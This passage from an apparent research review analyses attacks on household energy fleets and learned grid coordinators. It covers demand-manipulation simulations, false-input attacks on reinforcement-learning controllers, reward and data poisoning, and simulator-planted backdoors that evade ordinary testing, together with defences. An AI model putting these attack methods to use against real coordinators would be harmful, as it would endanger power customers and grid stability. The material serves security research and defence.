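I is the current and Iₜₕ is the threshold at which the relay starts to respond, which is twice the line's limit. A line at three times its limit would disconnect in just under a second, and a line at 2.2 times its limit in nearly four seconds, but a line at 1.9 times its limit would stay connected indefinitely. This threshold is generous because, although operators allow overloads in emergencies, a line that runs far above its limit sags and may touch a tree. The first model probably overstates the number of line failures, and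 the second may understate it.

Another of their tests came closer to disconnecting generators than the conclusion suggests. After a large rise in demand followed by a larger fall, the frequency settled at 61.7 hertz. Generators in the model disconnect instantly at 61.8 hertz, so none disconnected immediately. But they also disconnect after 30 seconds above 61.6 hertz, so the outcome would depend on how quickly the operator could lower the frequency.

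Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) answered in *MaDIoT 2.0* that attacks could succeed more often and with fewer devices than the evenly spread attacks in the earlier studies if the attacker knew more about the grid and its current state.

### Attacks through aggregators in Sweden

In the studies from 2017 to 2022, the attacker has to infect a very large number of devices. Myrén and colleagues consider an attacker who reaches devices through aggregators, and they compare the power required with Sweden's flexible capacity and reserves. They simulated an 8% rise in demand, equivalent to the loss of the Oskarshamn 3 reactor in 2011, on the earlier nine-node grid and on a more detailed model of a Hawaiian island. They chose the nine-node grid because it came much closer to the frequency that Sweden had recorded.

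They then raised demand by 8%, 9.4% and 12% of Swedish generation, to match the three Nordic accidents of 1,400, 1,675 and 2,130 megawatts. In the largest case the frequency fell to 49.17 hertz, compared with 49.3 in the real accident, which had started from a slightly higher frequency. All three cases fell below their threshold of 49.5 hertz. A sudden fall in demand had a slightly larger effect than an equal rise, and the frequency peaked at 50.88 hertz in the 12% case. There is no Swedish accident to check this result against.

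In the simulation, switching demand up and back again, even many times, pushed the frequency no lower than a single lasting change, and the swings did not keep growing. Alternating between extra and reduced demand had a bigger effect, mainly because the total swing in power was twice as large. The frequency then peaked at 51.11 hertz, still below the 52 hertz at which, according to the paper, power stations disconnect. Repeated swings could also wear out or damage equipment, which the simulation did not cover.

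Reserves made a large difference in the one test that accounted for them directly. An attack that used all of Sweden's large batteries, about 1,000 megawatts in 2025, to add supply or cut demand would raise the grid's frequency to 50.4 hertz. When Myrén and colleagues subtracted 782 megawatts of reserves from the attack and simulated the remainder, the frequency stayed within its normal range. This assumes that reserves respond instantly and in full, which real reserves do not.

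In their abstract, they say that an attack needs a large amount of power, but that present flexible capacity could potentially be enough to disrupt the grid nationally. In their conclusion, they call such attacks feasible in 2025. Their numbers support the more cautious abstract better. They describe all three cases as needing less than the 1,747 megawatts of flexible capacity estimated for 2025, but the largest needs 2,130 megawatts. The smallest would take 80% of the estimated capacity, most of which is outside the home. They point out that an attacker might also reach devices that nobody yet uses for flexibility, but they do not estimate how many.

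"Disrupt" also has a limited meaning here, since the real accidents behind the three cases never led to load shedding. The simulated grid settled in about 12 seconds, versus roughly 30 in reality, and the model had no line limits or protective relays. The model gives a reasonable estimate of the first dip in frequency but is of little use for predicting whether a blackout would follow.

### Why the results differ

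| Study | Grid model | Load shedding | Change in demand | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohsenian-Rad and Leon-Garcia | 24 nodes, line flows only | No | Up to 400 MW added | One line overloaded |
| Dabrowski and colleagues | Continental Europe as one machine | Counted as success | Below 4% | Load shedding starts |
| Soltan and colleagues, frequency | 9 nodes | No | 30% rise | Complete blackout |
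| Soltan and colleagues, lines | Polish grid, 2008 | Not fully | 1% rise | 86% outage |
| Huang and colleagues | Over 5,000 nodes | Yes | 10% rise | 5% of demand shed |
| Myrén and colleagues | 9 nodes, scaled to Sweden | No | 8–12% of Swedish generation | Frequency falls as low as 49.17 Hz |

The studies disagree partly because they define a successful attack differently. Dabrowski and colleagues would have counted the 10% case of Huang and colleagues as a success because customers lost power, while Huang and colleagues took it as evidence that the protections worked. In the British load shedding of August 2019, customers also lost power and the protections worked.

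Where the studies actually conflict, the main reason is how they treat protections, as the three runs on the nine-node grid show. If the protection equipment works as intended, a large attack is more likely to cause load shedding than a complete collapse. Huang and colleagues assumed that it does, but acknowledge that misconfigured protection has started real blackouts. A model with perfect protections would have missed the disconnection of small generators and trains in the British accident.

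The percentages are hard to compare between grids. Texas holds reserves equal to about 4% of its peak demand. Continental Europe plans for a loss of 3,000 megawatts, which was only about 1% of its demand even at the hour of lowest demand in 2016. A change of a few per cent is therefore much more serious in Europe than in Texas. The Swedish percentages are relative to Swedish generation, although generators across the whole Nordic grid share the imbalance.

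The size of the grid model limits which failures a simulation can show. If the model treats all the generators as one machine, it cannot show regions falling out of step with each other, and a nine-node grid has too few lines for a long chain of failures. Larger models can show more of these failures but are harder to check. For example, Huang and colleagues had to keep the name and layout of their grid confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat their work.

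Inertia can change the result even when everything else stays the same. Soltan and colleagues simulated the nine-node grid with high and low inertia, and some changes in demand crossed the generators' limits only when inertia was low. Dabrowski and colleagues found the same pattern for Europe. An attack that stays within the limits in one simulation may therefore cross them during a windy hour some years later, when inertia could be lower.

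All these studies also assume that the attacker's devices are unusually responsive. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker has full control and that every device changes at the same moment. Real devices are slower. Soltan and colleagues note that air conditioners can take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, and commands to a household fleet may first have to pass through several manufacturers' cloud services. If the changes are spread over even a few seconds, the reserves have time to start. Attacks that overload lines depend less on speed, because an overload can build up over minutes.

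According to Maleki and colleagues, researchers commonly go further and assume an attacker who knows everything about the system and a defender who does nothing. The results then describe the worst case, which is useful for planning, but they give little evidence of how likely it is. None of the models includes a coordinator or a policy. The devices do what the attacker wants, as they would after a takeover, so the results cannot show how much of that power an attacker could move with false inputs or poisoning.

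Finally, the attacker can use only devices that are able to respond. For a rise in demand, that excludes cars that are away or fully charged and heat pumps already running at full power. EnergyHub's fleet, one of the largest described earlier, has a stated 3,400 megawatts spread over more than 150 utilities, well short of the 8,200 megawatts in the 10% case. A fleet of a few thousand megawatts on a grid the size of the one Huang and colleagues studied would fall between their 1% and 10% cases. They report no results in that range, which is the one that matters most for household fleets.

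### A forecast of 92.1%

The simulations above estimate the effects of an attack, while Centrii, a London company, has forecast the likelihood of one. Its forecast covers large batteries connected to the grid, not household devices. *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Centrii sees a 92.1% chance of at least one major attack, affecting a million people or more, by 2031. The chance drops to 61.4% if operators have to certify their systems to an industrial security standard and practise their response every quarter.

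Centrii obtained the figure from 10,000 runs of a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from preset ranges and counts how often a given result occurs. The inputs included assumed rates of successful break-ins, an assumed 15% yearly improvement in attackers' abilities, and battery storage growth of 25 to 35% a year. Zorz points out that nothing like the predicted attack has happened yet, and that the result reflects the inputs at least as much as the grid.

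A simple calculation shows how much depends on them. If the risk were the same in each of five years, a total of 92.1% would mean a chance of about 40% every year:

1 − (1 − 0.40)⁵ ≈ 0.92

With a yearly chance of 4% instead, the total would be about 18%. There are no past attacks of this kind to count, so it is hard to say which yearly figure is closer to the truth. Running the simulation 10,000 times reduces only its random error, to about half a percentage point, so the decimal place implies more precision than the assumptions support. The drop to 61.4% also depends on how much protection the company assumed that certification and practice would give.

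The problem of scale in the academic studies also carries over to the forecast. Zorz found two estimates of the number of batteries an attacker would need, about a hundredfold apart, in the same document with no attempt to reconcile them. The larger estimate is for the whole Texas grid. Centrii extrapolated the smaller one from research in which an attack pushed the frequency outside its normal operating range. In the Nordic grid, the lower limit of that range is more than one hertz above the frequency at which load shedding starts.

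## Can false inputs make a learned coordinator misuse its fleet?

An attacker who can only falsify a coordinator's inputs has less control over the fleet than the attackers in the simulations above, because the policy still chooses the commands. An early paper, *Adversarial Attack for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Demand Response* (2021), warned that small changes to the input data could mislead a learned controller. Later experiments support this, but they all took place in simulators, and the most dramatic result for a home battery came from false data that an operator would probably notice.

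### The problem in formal terms

The usual definition comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They take the ordinary reinforcement learning problem and add an attacker, ν, who shows the policy a false state in place of the true state s:

ν(s) ∈ B(s)

B(s) is the set of false states the attacker may choose from. It usually contains every state within a fixed distance of the true one, such as all readings off by no more than 5%. The policy chooses its action based on the false state ν(s), but the real system evolves from the true state s. For example, a household whose car charges early because of a false price still pays the true price.

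The defender wants the policy π with the best worst-case return:

max over π of min over ν of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where π chooses each action from ν(s)

Protecting a coordinator against false inputs is hard. Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no policy that is best in every state, because protecting one situation can mean doing worse in another. In their toy problem with three states, the policy that would ordinarily be best gets no reward once an attacker mixes up the states it sees. A policy that acts at random does better because it ignores its inputs, so false ones can't mislead it. Similarly, a coordinator that ignores the price can't be misled by a false one, but it doesn't save the household any money.

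They also proved a limit on the damage:

loss from the attack ≤ α × largest change in the action probabilities that a permitted false state can cause

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest single reward. This gives designers a reason to prefer policies that react smoothly to their inputs. As a guarantee it is weak. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while two returns can never differ by more than 200 times that reward. The limit therefore rules something out only if the action probabilities change by less than about 1%.

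False inputs can exploit a neural network's overreaction to tiny changes, but they can also mislead a policy that has no neural network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple program of this kind that finds its way across a small grid of squares. When an attacker misreported its position by one square, the program repeatedly moved into a trap. Its policy was perfect for accurate observations but had no way to allow for false ones.

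### Why a shared feed matters more than one home's sensor

Much of what a coordinator observes is the same for every home in an area. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a battery controller on 31 inputs. They list 21 that are weather readings, electricity prices, grid carbon intensity and forecasts. Only four describe the home itself: its demand, solar output, battery charge and net consumption.

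A false reading from one home's meter affects only that home, by a few kilowatts at most. A false price in a feed that serves 10,000 homes pushes them all in the same direction in the same hour. Independent sensor faults partly cancel out. If each of N homes is off by about d kilowatts in a random direction, the total is off by about d√N, or 100d for 10,000 homes. If all the errors have the same cause, the total is off by dN, or 10,000d. An attacker could in principle bias every home's sensor the same way, but would need access to all the sensors or to the platform that collects their readings, which is close to a takeover.

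The one estimate of physical harm from false prices is small. *Securing demand–response in smart grids* models an attacker and a defender, both trained by reinforcement learning, on a 34-node test network. The worst attack left 1.96% of demand unserved, and the defence reduced that by 50 to 70%.

Research on shared signals doesn't always address false signals that reach every device, the case that matters most to a grid because it could shift the whole fleet's demand at once. In the charging scheme of *Fair and Efficient Distributed EV Charging Coordination Using Threshold Cryptography* (2026), every car receives the same signal and works out its own charging plan, and the process repeats until the plans settle. The paper considers an attacker who falsifies the signal for some cars so that their owners pay more. It leaves out false signals that reach every car alike, because these would not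 favour some owners over others.

### One battery in a simulated building

Broda-Milian and colleagues tested their controller in CityLearn, using recorded data from Californian homes. The controller charged and discharged one building's battery to reduce and smooth the building's demand. CityLearn scores each result relative to the same building without a controller, so 1 means no benefit and lower is better. The attacker could read the policy and alter its inputs, a strong assumption the researchers chose to find the upper limit of the risk.

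| Condition | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping (change from hour to hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Attack that causes any wrong action, weaker version | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.27 |
| Attack that causes any wrong action, stronger version | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| Attack that causes the worst action | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

The milder attacks changed about 99% of the controller's actions but did little harm, since charging slightly more or less than ideal hardly matters. The strongest attack raised consumption to more than three times what it was without a controller. A battery uses little energy itself, so the measure probably counts what the building draws from the grid without subtracting what the battery sends back. The strongest attack also left obvious traces, changing the temperature readings by several degrees every hour. Its alterations were about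 ten times as large as those of the milder attacks.

The researchers then limited the attacker to input changes small enough to pass a statistical test. Under this limit, a controller that could choose any charging power lost 0.104 on the consumption score, while one trained with the same algorithm but restricted to 20 fixed levels lost only 0.025, probably because a small change in the inputs often doesn't change which level the controller chooses. The restriction did not reduce normal performance.

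Fixed levels help against small alterations but not against large ones, since the controller whose consumption more than tripled had them. They also made little difference to ramping, which worsened by 0.142 with fixed levels and by 0.156 without.

Even for the more vulnerable controllers, the hidden attack erased most of the savings. These controllers normally scored about as well as the one with fixed levels, so the attack would have raised their scores from roughly 0.88 to just under 1, where 1 is what the building would use without any controller. The owner would pay more, but nothing about the building would look unusual from the grid.

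Ordinary sensor noise is a poor test of these weaknesses. Random errors of up to a fifth of an input's range had no significant effect on the controller with fixed levels. An attacker who had only a record of the policy's past inputs and actions did much more damage than random noise of the same size. But to cancel that controller's benefit, this attacker needed changes about four times as large as those the statistical test could miss.

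Broda-Milian and colleagues argue that altering sensor data takes less access than seizing the controller, and that it could hide the cause of the problem. This is plausible for a home system but less convincing for a company's coordinator, because somebody who can read the policy and rewrite most of its inputs already has extensive access to the platform. An attacker with only the price feed would control far fewer inputs, but that may still be enough in some cases. According to *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on reinforcement learning, earlier work found that altering only some of a policy's inputs can significantly change its decisions.

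### From one building to a fleet

The experiment shows that a controller trained on realistic data can make costly choices when given plausible false inputs, but it did not measure how many megawatts an attacker could shift. The attacker tailored the false data to one building, hour by hour. In a fleet, homes that run the same policy would share its weaknesses, but their batteries would hold different amounts of charge and their occupants would be doing different things. The same false weather report might therefore make one home charge its battery and leave its neighbour unaffected. A very low false price seems more likely to make most homes respond the same way, but the experiment did not test this.

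CityLearn itself is another limitation. Vázquez-Canteli, Dey and colleagues (2020) present it in *CityLearn* as a common standard for comparing learning methods for demand response. It works in one-hour steps and does not model the physics of the grid, as *PowerGridworld* (2021) points out, so it can't show a fall in frequency or an overloaded line. A score of 3.27 compares one building with itself and does not measure a grid's reserves.

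Some work covers several buildings. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a review, describes an experiment published in *Applied Energy* in 2022. Each building had its own learning program and used observations from the others to make a joint decision. One malicious member misreported its state to mislead the rest, and ramping was 41.43% higher than without an attack. Another review, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports the same weakness in other cooperative systems, where manipulating one member's observations lowered the whole team's reward.

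This complicates the argument about single sensors. If homes act on each other's reports, one home's false data can spread, and the attacker may not need a shared feed. However, Broda-Milian and colleagues think ramping is unlikely to affect grid stability unless it comes with high consumption or high peaks.

### Learned controllers for the grid itself

Researchers have tested some learned controllers for power networks more thoroughly than those for homes. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested winning controllers from the Learning to Run a Power Network competition. These controllers reroute power and adjust generators to prevent a blackout in a simulated grid. Each test lasted up to 864 five-minute steps, or three days.

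The adversary in this study disconnected power lines but left the controller's observations accurate, so this was not an observation attack. The study tested whether a policy that does well in normal conditions can cope with deliberate interference.

The controllers mostly couldn't keep the grid running under attack. One winning controller lasted an average of 738 steps, or about 61 hours, without interference, but only 46 steps, or less than four hours, against an adversary trained to defeat it. Random disconnections were nearly as damaging, at 65 steps, so this controller coped poorly with any lost line. Another winner lasted all 864 steps without interference, 104 with random disconnections and 7 against a trained adversary.

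An adversary trained against one controller also did well against others, and Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping a policy secret is not enough to protect it. Competition results were also a poor guide to robustness. The winner did much better than the third-placed controller in normal conditions, but against an adversary trained on the winner, it lasted 18 steps and the third-placed controller lasted 98. The winner was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the adversary had learned to beat it in particular.

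These controllers date from 2020, but *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments on a small test grid, found that controllers still struggle against an opponent. It also found that they do better with a smaller set of possible actions, which fits the battery result, where choosing from 20 fixed power levels was safer than choosing any level freely.

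A study of voltage control comes closer to household devices and does involve false readings. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) trained a controller for solar inverters, batteries and voltage equipment on a 123-node test network. Over 50 simulated days without an attack, they counted 650 cases in which voltage was more than 5% from its nominal value. False voltage readings raised the count to 3,000 or 5,437, depending on how the attacker chose them.

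The attack that caused fewer violations lowered the controller's reward more, so reward alone can be a misleading measure of safety. The false readings could be off by up to 10% of the nominal voltage, twice the deviation the network allows, so a real operator might well notice some of them.

Frequency control has the same problem. *Securing Cyber-Physical LFC Systems* (Dini, Sheshyekani and Dagdougui, 2026) examines how small changes to the observations affect a group of learned controllers that adjust generation to keep the frequency steady. It proposes an extra phase of training as a defence.

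### Training a policy to expect false inputs

Adversarial training exposes a policy to attacks while it learns, so that it finds actions that work despite them. After Chung and Zhang trained their controller on the more harmful kind of false reading, it had no voltage violations under either kind. A controller trained on the less harmful kind had none under that kind but 257 under the other. Both also did slightly better than the original controller when there was no attack. But the tests used the same two attack methods and the same 10% limit as the training, so an attacker who does something else might still cause violations.

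Pan and colleagues also found that the strength of the training opponent mattered. After further training against their learned adversary, the controller lasted 333 steps, or nearly 28 hours, instead of 46. It also stopped having blackouts in normal conditions. When trained against random disconnections instead, it lasted only 24 steps against the learned adversary.

Adversarial training can also ruin a policy. When Zhang and colleagues tried a simple version in 2020 on a simulated hopping robot, attacking half the training steps cut the robot's reward without attacks from about 3,168 to 174, and its reward under attack was even lower. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in adversarial training, each bad action affects the situations that follow, so strong attacks can make the task impossible to learn, while weak ones teach the policy little.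 Chung and Zhang dealt with this by letting the controller learn normal operation first and then attacking only some of the time.

A smoothness penalty lowers the policy's training score if its actions change a lot within the permitted range of false inputs, without staging attacks on the task. Training against a learned adversary instead alternates between teaching a second program to mislead the policy and teaching the policy to resist it. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on simulated running robots. In the results below, the policies they trained against an adversary also had a memory of past observations, which makes a single false observation less important.

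| Training method | "Cheetah", normal | "Cheetah", worst attack | "Ant", normal | "Ant", worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,117 | −660 | 5,687 | −872 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,632 | 3,028 | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Learned adversary, with memory | 5,766 | 2,485 | 5,612 | 716 |
| Both | 6,157 | 4,806 | 5,359 | 3,765 |

The numbers are rewards, and a negative one means the attack made the robot run the wrong way. The smoothness penalty kept the cheetah running under attack but halved its normal reward. Combining the methods gave the best protection on both robots, with a much smaller loss of reward in normal conditions. Controlling a robot's gait is very different from responding to a household's tariff, so the results are better evidence about the methods than about energy.

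The results for the home battery were less encouraging. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that training against a learned adversary almost eliminated the effect of that type of adversary and reduced the harm from every other attack they tried. But the hardened controller used more electricity than the ordinary one, both in normal operation and under the milder attacks. The researchers do not generally recommend the method for this task, though they think it could make sense for a hydroelectric plant or a very large battery. A fleet resembles a home battery because each household would pay for the extra electricity every day, but it also resembles a large installation because a successful attack could affect all the households together.

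*Enhancing Cyber-Resilience in Integrated Energy System Scheduling with Demand Response* (2023) also applies the formal definition above to scheduling electricity, gas and heat with flexible demand. Wu and colleagues point to the computing power that adversarial training needs, and to evidence that more sophisticated attacks may still defeat the best defences. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) conclude that effective attacks also get past distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate a larger one and so reacts more smoothly.

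All of these methods depend on the set B(s). A policy trained for readings that are 10% off has no guarantee when they are 15% off. Choosing a limit is easier for a voltage, which should stay near a known value, than for a price. In the earlier charging example, both 10 and 30 pence are ordinary prices. A false price of 10 pence at six in the evening is a third of the true price, and a policy trained to allow for errors that large would have trouble responding to real price changes.

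### Checking the inputs

An operator can also try to catch false data before the policy uses them, and even a crude check helps. When Broda-Milian and colleagues barred the attacker from using impossible values, such as negative sunshine, the harm from their hidden attack fell by more than a third.

The researchers compared a year of altered observations with the originals, and a statistical test showed no suspicious difference. But the altered data varied more from one hour to the next, and the same test clearly separated the two sets when applied to those hourly changes. That comparison used a whole year of data, though. Individually, 97.6% of the altered changes were within the normal range, so a brief attack could end before the pattern emerged.

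The test also compared inputs with the true observations, which no operator would have. An operator would have to use past data, which go out of date when the weather is unusual or the household buys an electric car. A sensitive detector would then raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of readings, a fleet of 10,000 homes, each reporting once an hour, would produce about 100 false alarms every hour.

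Watching whether the coordinator seems to be working normally may not reveal an attack. *Fair and Efficient Distributed EV Charging Coordination Using Threshold Cryptography* proves that, in its own scheme and under the attack it considers, the cars' charging plans still settle as usual, but on the wrong result.

Many detection methods need a detailed model of the local network, which an aggregator may not have. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (Algikar, Fenu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that works without one. The defence introduces its own disturbances and updates its estimate of whether an attack is under way. It detected attacks effectively on test networks with 13 and 123 nodes, including when the attacker differed from the defender's assumptions and when the network's connections changed.

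Shared feeds are the most dangerous inputs for an attacker to falsify, but they are probably also the easiest to check. An aggregator can compare its price feed with the prices the market publishes, and its weather forecast with one from another supplier. It has no such second source for the charge in a customer's battery. The comparison helps only if the two sources are independent, and the coordinator needs a safe fallback when they disagree, such as charging on a fixed timetable until somebody finds the fault. A safety filter could limit the coordinator's commands in the meantime, whichever source was right.

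## Can an attacker corrupt what the coordinator learns?

Checking the inputs doesn't help if poisoning has already corrupted the policy. In some experiments, altering about 1% of the training data was enough to corrupt it.

No public report describes an attacker poisoning a coordinator that was running real household devices. This is only weak reassurance, because few learned coordinators seem to be in use and some kinds of poisoning are hard to notice. Researchers have studied poisoning less than false inputs. *Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024), a review of attacks on machine learning in power grids, attributes this to an assumption that training is secure. Whether an aggregator's training is secure depends on where its training material comes from.

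### What the attacker has to reach

An attacker who corrupts rewards changes the scores a policy receives while it learns. In the earlier charging example, an attacker might remove the £10 penalty for an undercharged car from some of the training nights, and the policy would then learn that leaving the car empty is sometimes cheapest. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh made a policy perform poorly by corrupting the rewards in a small fraction of training steps, without needing to know the learning algorithm. Such attacks can't succeed in every setting, and *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) sets out the conditions under which they can for a simplified class of problems.

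An aggregator would probably calculate rewards on its own servers, so an attacker would have to break into them to change the formula. But the formula needs meter readings and battery levels from people's homes, and someone who tampers with a device can falsify those for one home without breaking into the servers.

Logged data, the stored records of what the fleet observed and did, are easier for an attacker to reach because they pass through household devices and manufacturers' cloud services. Altering them can also harm a conventional coordinator's forecasts. Agah and colleagues describe an experiment in which altered records of past demand, temperature or both distorted a demand forecast, even with detectors in place.

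Earlier methods of planting a backdoor assumed an attacker who controlled the whole training process or could access the training computer's memory, according to *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026). At an energy company, getting that access would take a serious break-in or an insider. Rathbun and colleagues showed that whoever supplies the simulator could also plant a backdoor, without seeing or changing the rewards.

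Energy researchers share simulators such as CityLearn. *Towards Affordable Energy* (2026) introduces another, in which a utility learns what bill credits to offer many buildings. The simulator's code is open, so users can inspect it. A company that bought a closed simulator, or trained its policy on somebody else's computers, would have to trust the supplier.

In federated learning, homes train a shared model on their own data and send the company only their changes to it. To corrupt the model, an attacker needs control of only some participating devices and no access to the company's systems. However, the fleets described earlier send their readings to a central platform, and federated training of household coordinators still appears to be a research idea.

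*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) argues that grid operators often keep a secure copy of their control software, which makes a learned controller hard to compromise directly. This protects the controller only after training, so if an attacker corrupted the training, the secure copy is corrupt too.

### A poisoned energy price

*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-Driven Energy Pricing* (Gunn, Jang and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest experiment to a household fleet. A program learned to set energy prices for microgrids, which are small local networks with their own generation or storage, using data that the microgrids' controllers sent back. In the attack, a small fraction of those controllers sent data altered to push the program's learning in the wrong direction.

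Small alterations slowed the learning considerably, and larger ones made the program run at a loss. Customers paid more for energy, used their batteries less, and had higher peak demand. The attacker's assumed access is fairly realistic, because an aggregator's training data would also come from equipment it doesn't control.

Bad prices raise bills and peak demand day after day, rather than causing the sudden changes in demand that threaten a grid's frequency. An operator would probably notice a pricing program that was losing money, but some attackers might want this kind of harm. F-Secure's *threat analysis of a reinforcement learning trading algorithm*, which covers trading programs proposed for an energy flexibility market, lists manipulating prices for profit among an attacker's possible goals.

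### Backdoors in other learned controllers

A backdoor gives an attacker more control than false inputs do, because the attacker chooses the planted action in advance. The best evidence comes from studies of robots and games, not energy systems.

Rathbun and colleagues trained policies for three simulated robots in a corrupted simulator. The signal appeared in 1% of training steps, and the simulator also interfered with a smaller number of later steps.

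| Simulated task | Planted action followed the signal | Normal score, with backdoor | Normal score, clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopping robot | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reaching arm | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |

The running robot scored 6% lower than it did after clean training, and the other two scored slightly higher. These differences are about as large as the normal variation between runs, so nobody could have identified the corrupt policies by their scores. The researchers also trained policies for two physical robots this way, and the backdoors worked outside the simulator. When the signal was present, one robot drove into another at an intersection.

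Two older attacks did much worse on the three simulated tasks, even though they could read and change the rewards. One produced the planted action at most 66% of the time and the other less than 8%. Both were designed for tasks with a short list of possible actions, and they succeeded 88 to 100% of the time on four video games of that kind. Restricting a home battery to 20 fixed power levels helped against small false inputs, but these results give no reason to expect it would help against a backdoor.

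Logged data can carry a backdoor too. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested a policy that learned to drive by imitating recorded examples. Altering 2.31% of the records made it accelerate almost every time the trigger signal appeared, while its score in ordinary driving stayed close to normal. An energy company might train its first learned coordinator similarly, by having it imitate the existing optimiser's decisions.

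An active backdoor can do severe damage. On one simulated control task in *UNIDOOR* (2025), a policy with a backdoor averaged 238 points in normal use. When the backdoor was active all the time, the policy failed every attempt and averaged −859 points, far worse than acting at random.

It is hard to say how well any of this would transfer to a fleet. To use a backdoor, an attacker needs access to the training and later to something the policy observes. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that real attackers can often alter only some of a policy's observations, which laboratory studies had overlooked. A household coordinator observes many quantities that an outsider can't control, such as the true charge in thousands of batteries. In Rathbun and colleagues' simulated robot tests, the signal was also artificially easy for the policy to recognise, although the physical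 robots did recognise the signal through a real camera.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A company would normally test a new policy by running it on past or simulated nights and comparing its average return with that of the old one. Rathbun and colleagues' definition of a stealthy attack shows why this fails. The attacker wants

|V_backdoor(s) − V_clean(s)| ≈ 0 for every ordinary state s

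where V is the return a policy can expect from that state onwards. The signal occurs only outside the ordinary states. A test that contains only ordinary states therefore measures the one thing the attacker has taken care to leave unchanged.

In the charging example, a policy with a backdoor could wait until after eleven on every normal night and earn −£1.40, just as a clean policy would. If the signal never occurs in the test data, testing more nights won't reveal the backdoor. If the signal occurs by chance on one night in 100,000, a test of 10,000 nights has about a 10% chance of including it, and one bad night would hardly change the average. Checking the worst nights individually would work better, but the signal would still have to occur during the test.

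Ordinary tests are more useful against cruder poisoning. They would probably catch the pricing program that ran at a loss, or a policy trained on corrupted rewards to leave cars uncharged.

### Retraining on customers' data

If a company retrains its policy every week on records from its customers, an attacker gets a new chance each week to corrupt it, and may need to control only some of the devices that supply the records. Agah and colleagues expect learned systems in power grids to need fast and frequent updates, because renewable output and the weather keep changing. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2024) lists continuous adjustment of a model already in use as one way attackers can introduce poisoned data.

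Retraining can also trigger damage from corrupted earlier data. In *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, Yu, Kang and Zhang corrupted the logged data used in the first stage of training. The policy performed normally after that stage, so an aggregator that tested it only before release would have approved it. The policy then got significantly worse when it continued learning from live experience.

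A learned coordinator also influences its own future training data. If a corrupt policy charges cars at the wrong time, the records will contain many nights of badly timed charging and few of the better alternative. Accurate rewards may eventually correct this.

Stopping all retraining would prevent this kind of attack, but the policy would become outdated. A less drastic option is to retrain rarely, on data that somebody has had time to check.

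### When homes train the model together

The main attraction of federated learning is privacy. Detailed electricity readings can reveal when people are at home and when they sleep, as Husnoo, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *A Secure Federated Learning Framework for Residential Short Term Load Forecasting*, explain. In each round, the company sends the current model to every home. Each home trains it on its own data and returns an update, Δ, which says how much to change each of the model's internal settings. The company averages the updates from all N homes:

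new model = old model + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N

Plain averaging lets any single home shift the result by any amount. Suppose 99 homes report that a setting should rise by 1, and one hostile home reports that it should fall by 1,000. The average is about −9, so one home has reversed the result. The company can't check the data behind that report, because the data never left the home.

Robust averaging limits how far one participant can shift the result. The company can take the median, which is +1 in this example, or a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values for each setting and averages the rest. Another method, Krum, picks the single update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. Husnoo and colleagues have each home send only the direction of each change, up or down, so the hostile home has no more influence than any other. They tested this on demand forecasting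 with Australian household data and report that it resisted the attacks well.

Peivand and Nosratabadi (2026) applied robust averaging to reinforcement learning in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*. Four simulated microgrids jointly trained a policy to defend themselves against false data, partly by changing how they used their batteries. Hostile updates introduced by the researchers badly distorted the plain average. Their rule, which combines a trimmed mean with weights for how well each member performs, reduced the error in the combined update by 98.6%.

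This result is less reassuring than it looks. The hostile updates were off by 22 to 131 times the typical size of an honest update, so they were easy to recognise. The mathematical guarantee holds only if fewer than a quarter of the members are hostile, which with four members means none. The weights also depend on performance figures that the members themselves report, which a hostile member could presumably falsify. In the wider comparison, the new rule earned about 10% less reward than plain averaging on the larger test grid and slightly more on the smaller one. Krum, a much older method, earned the most on both.

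Backdoors are harder for all of these rules to stop, because the hostile updates may look much like honest ones. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes weighting each participant by how well its policy performs, but a policy with a good backdoor performs normally. Honest homes also differ from each other, so a rule strict enough to reject every unusual update may reject honest ones, such as those from the only home in the group with a heat pump.

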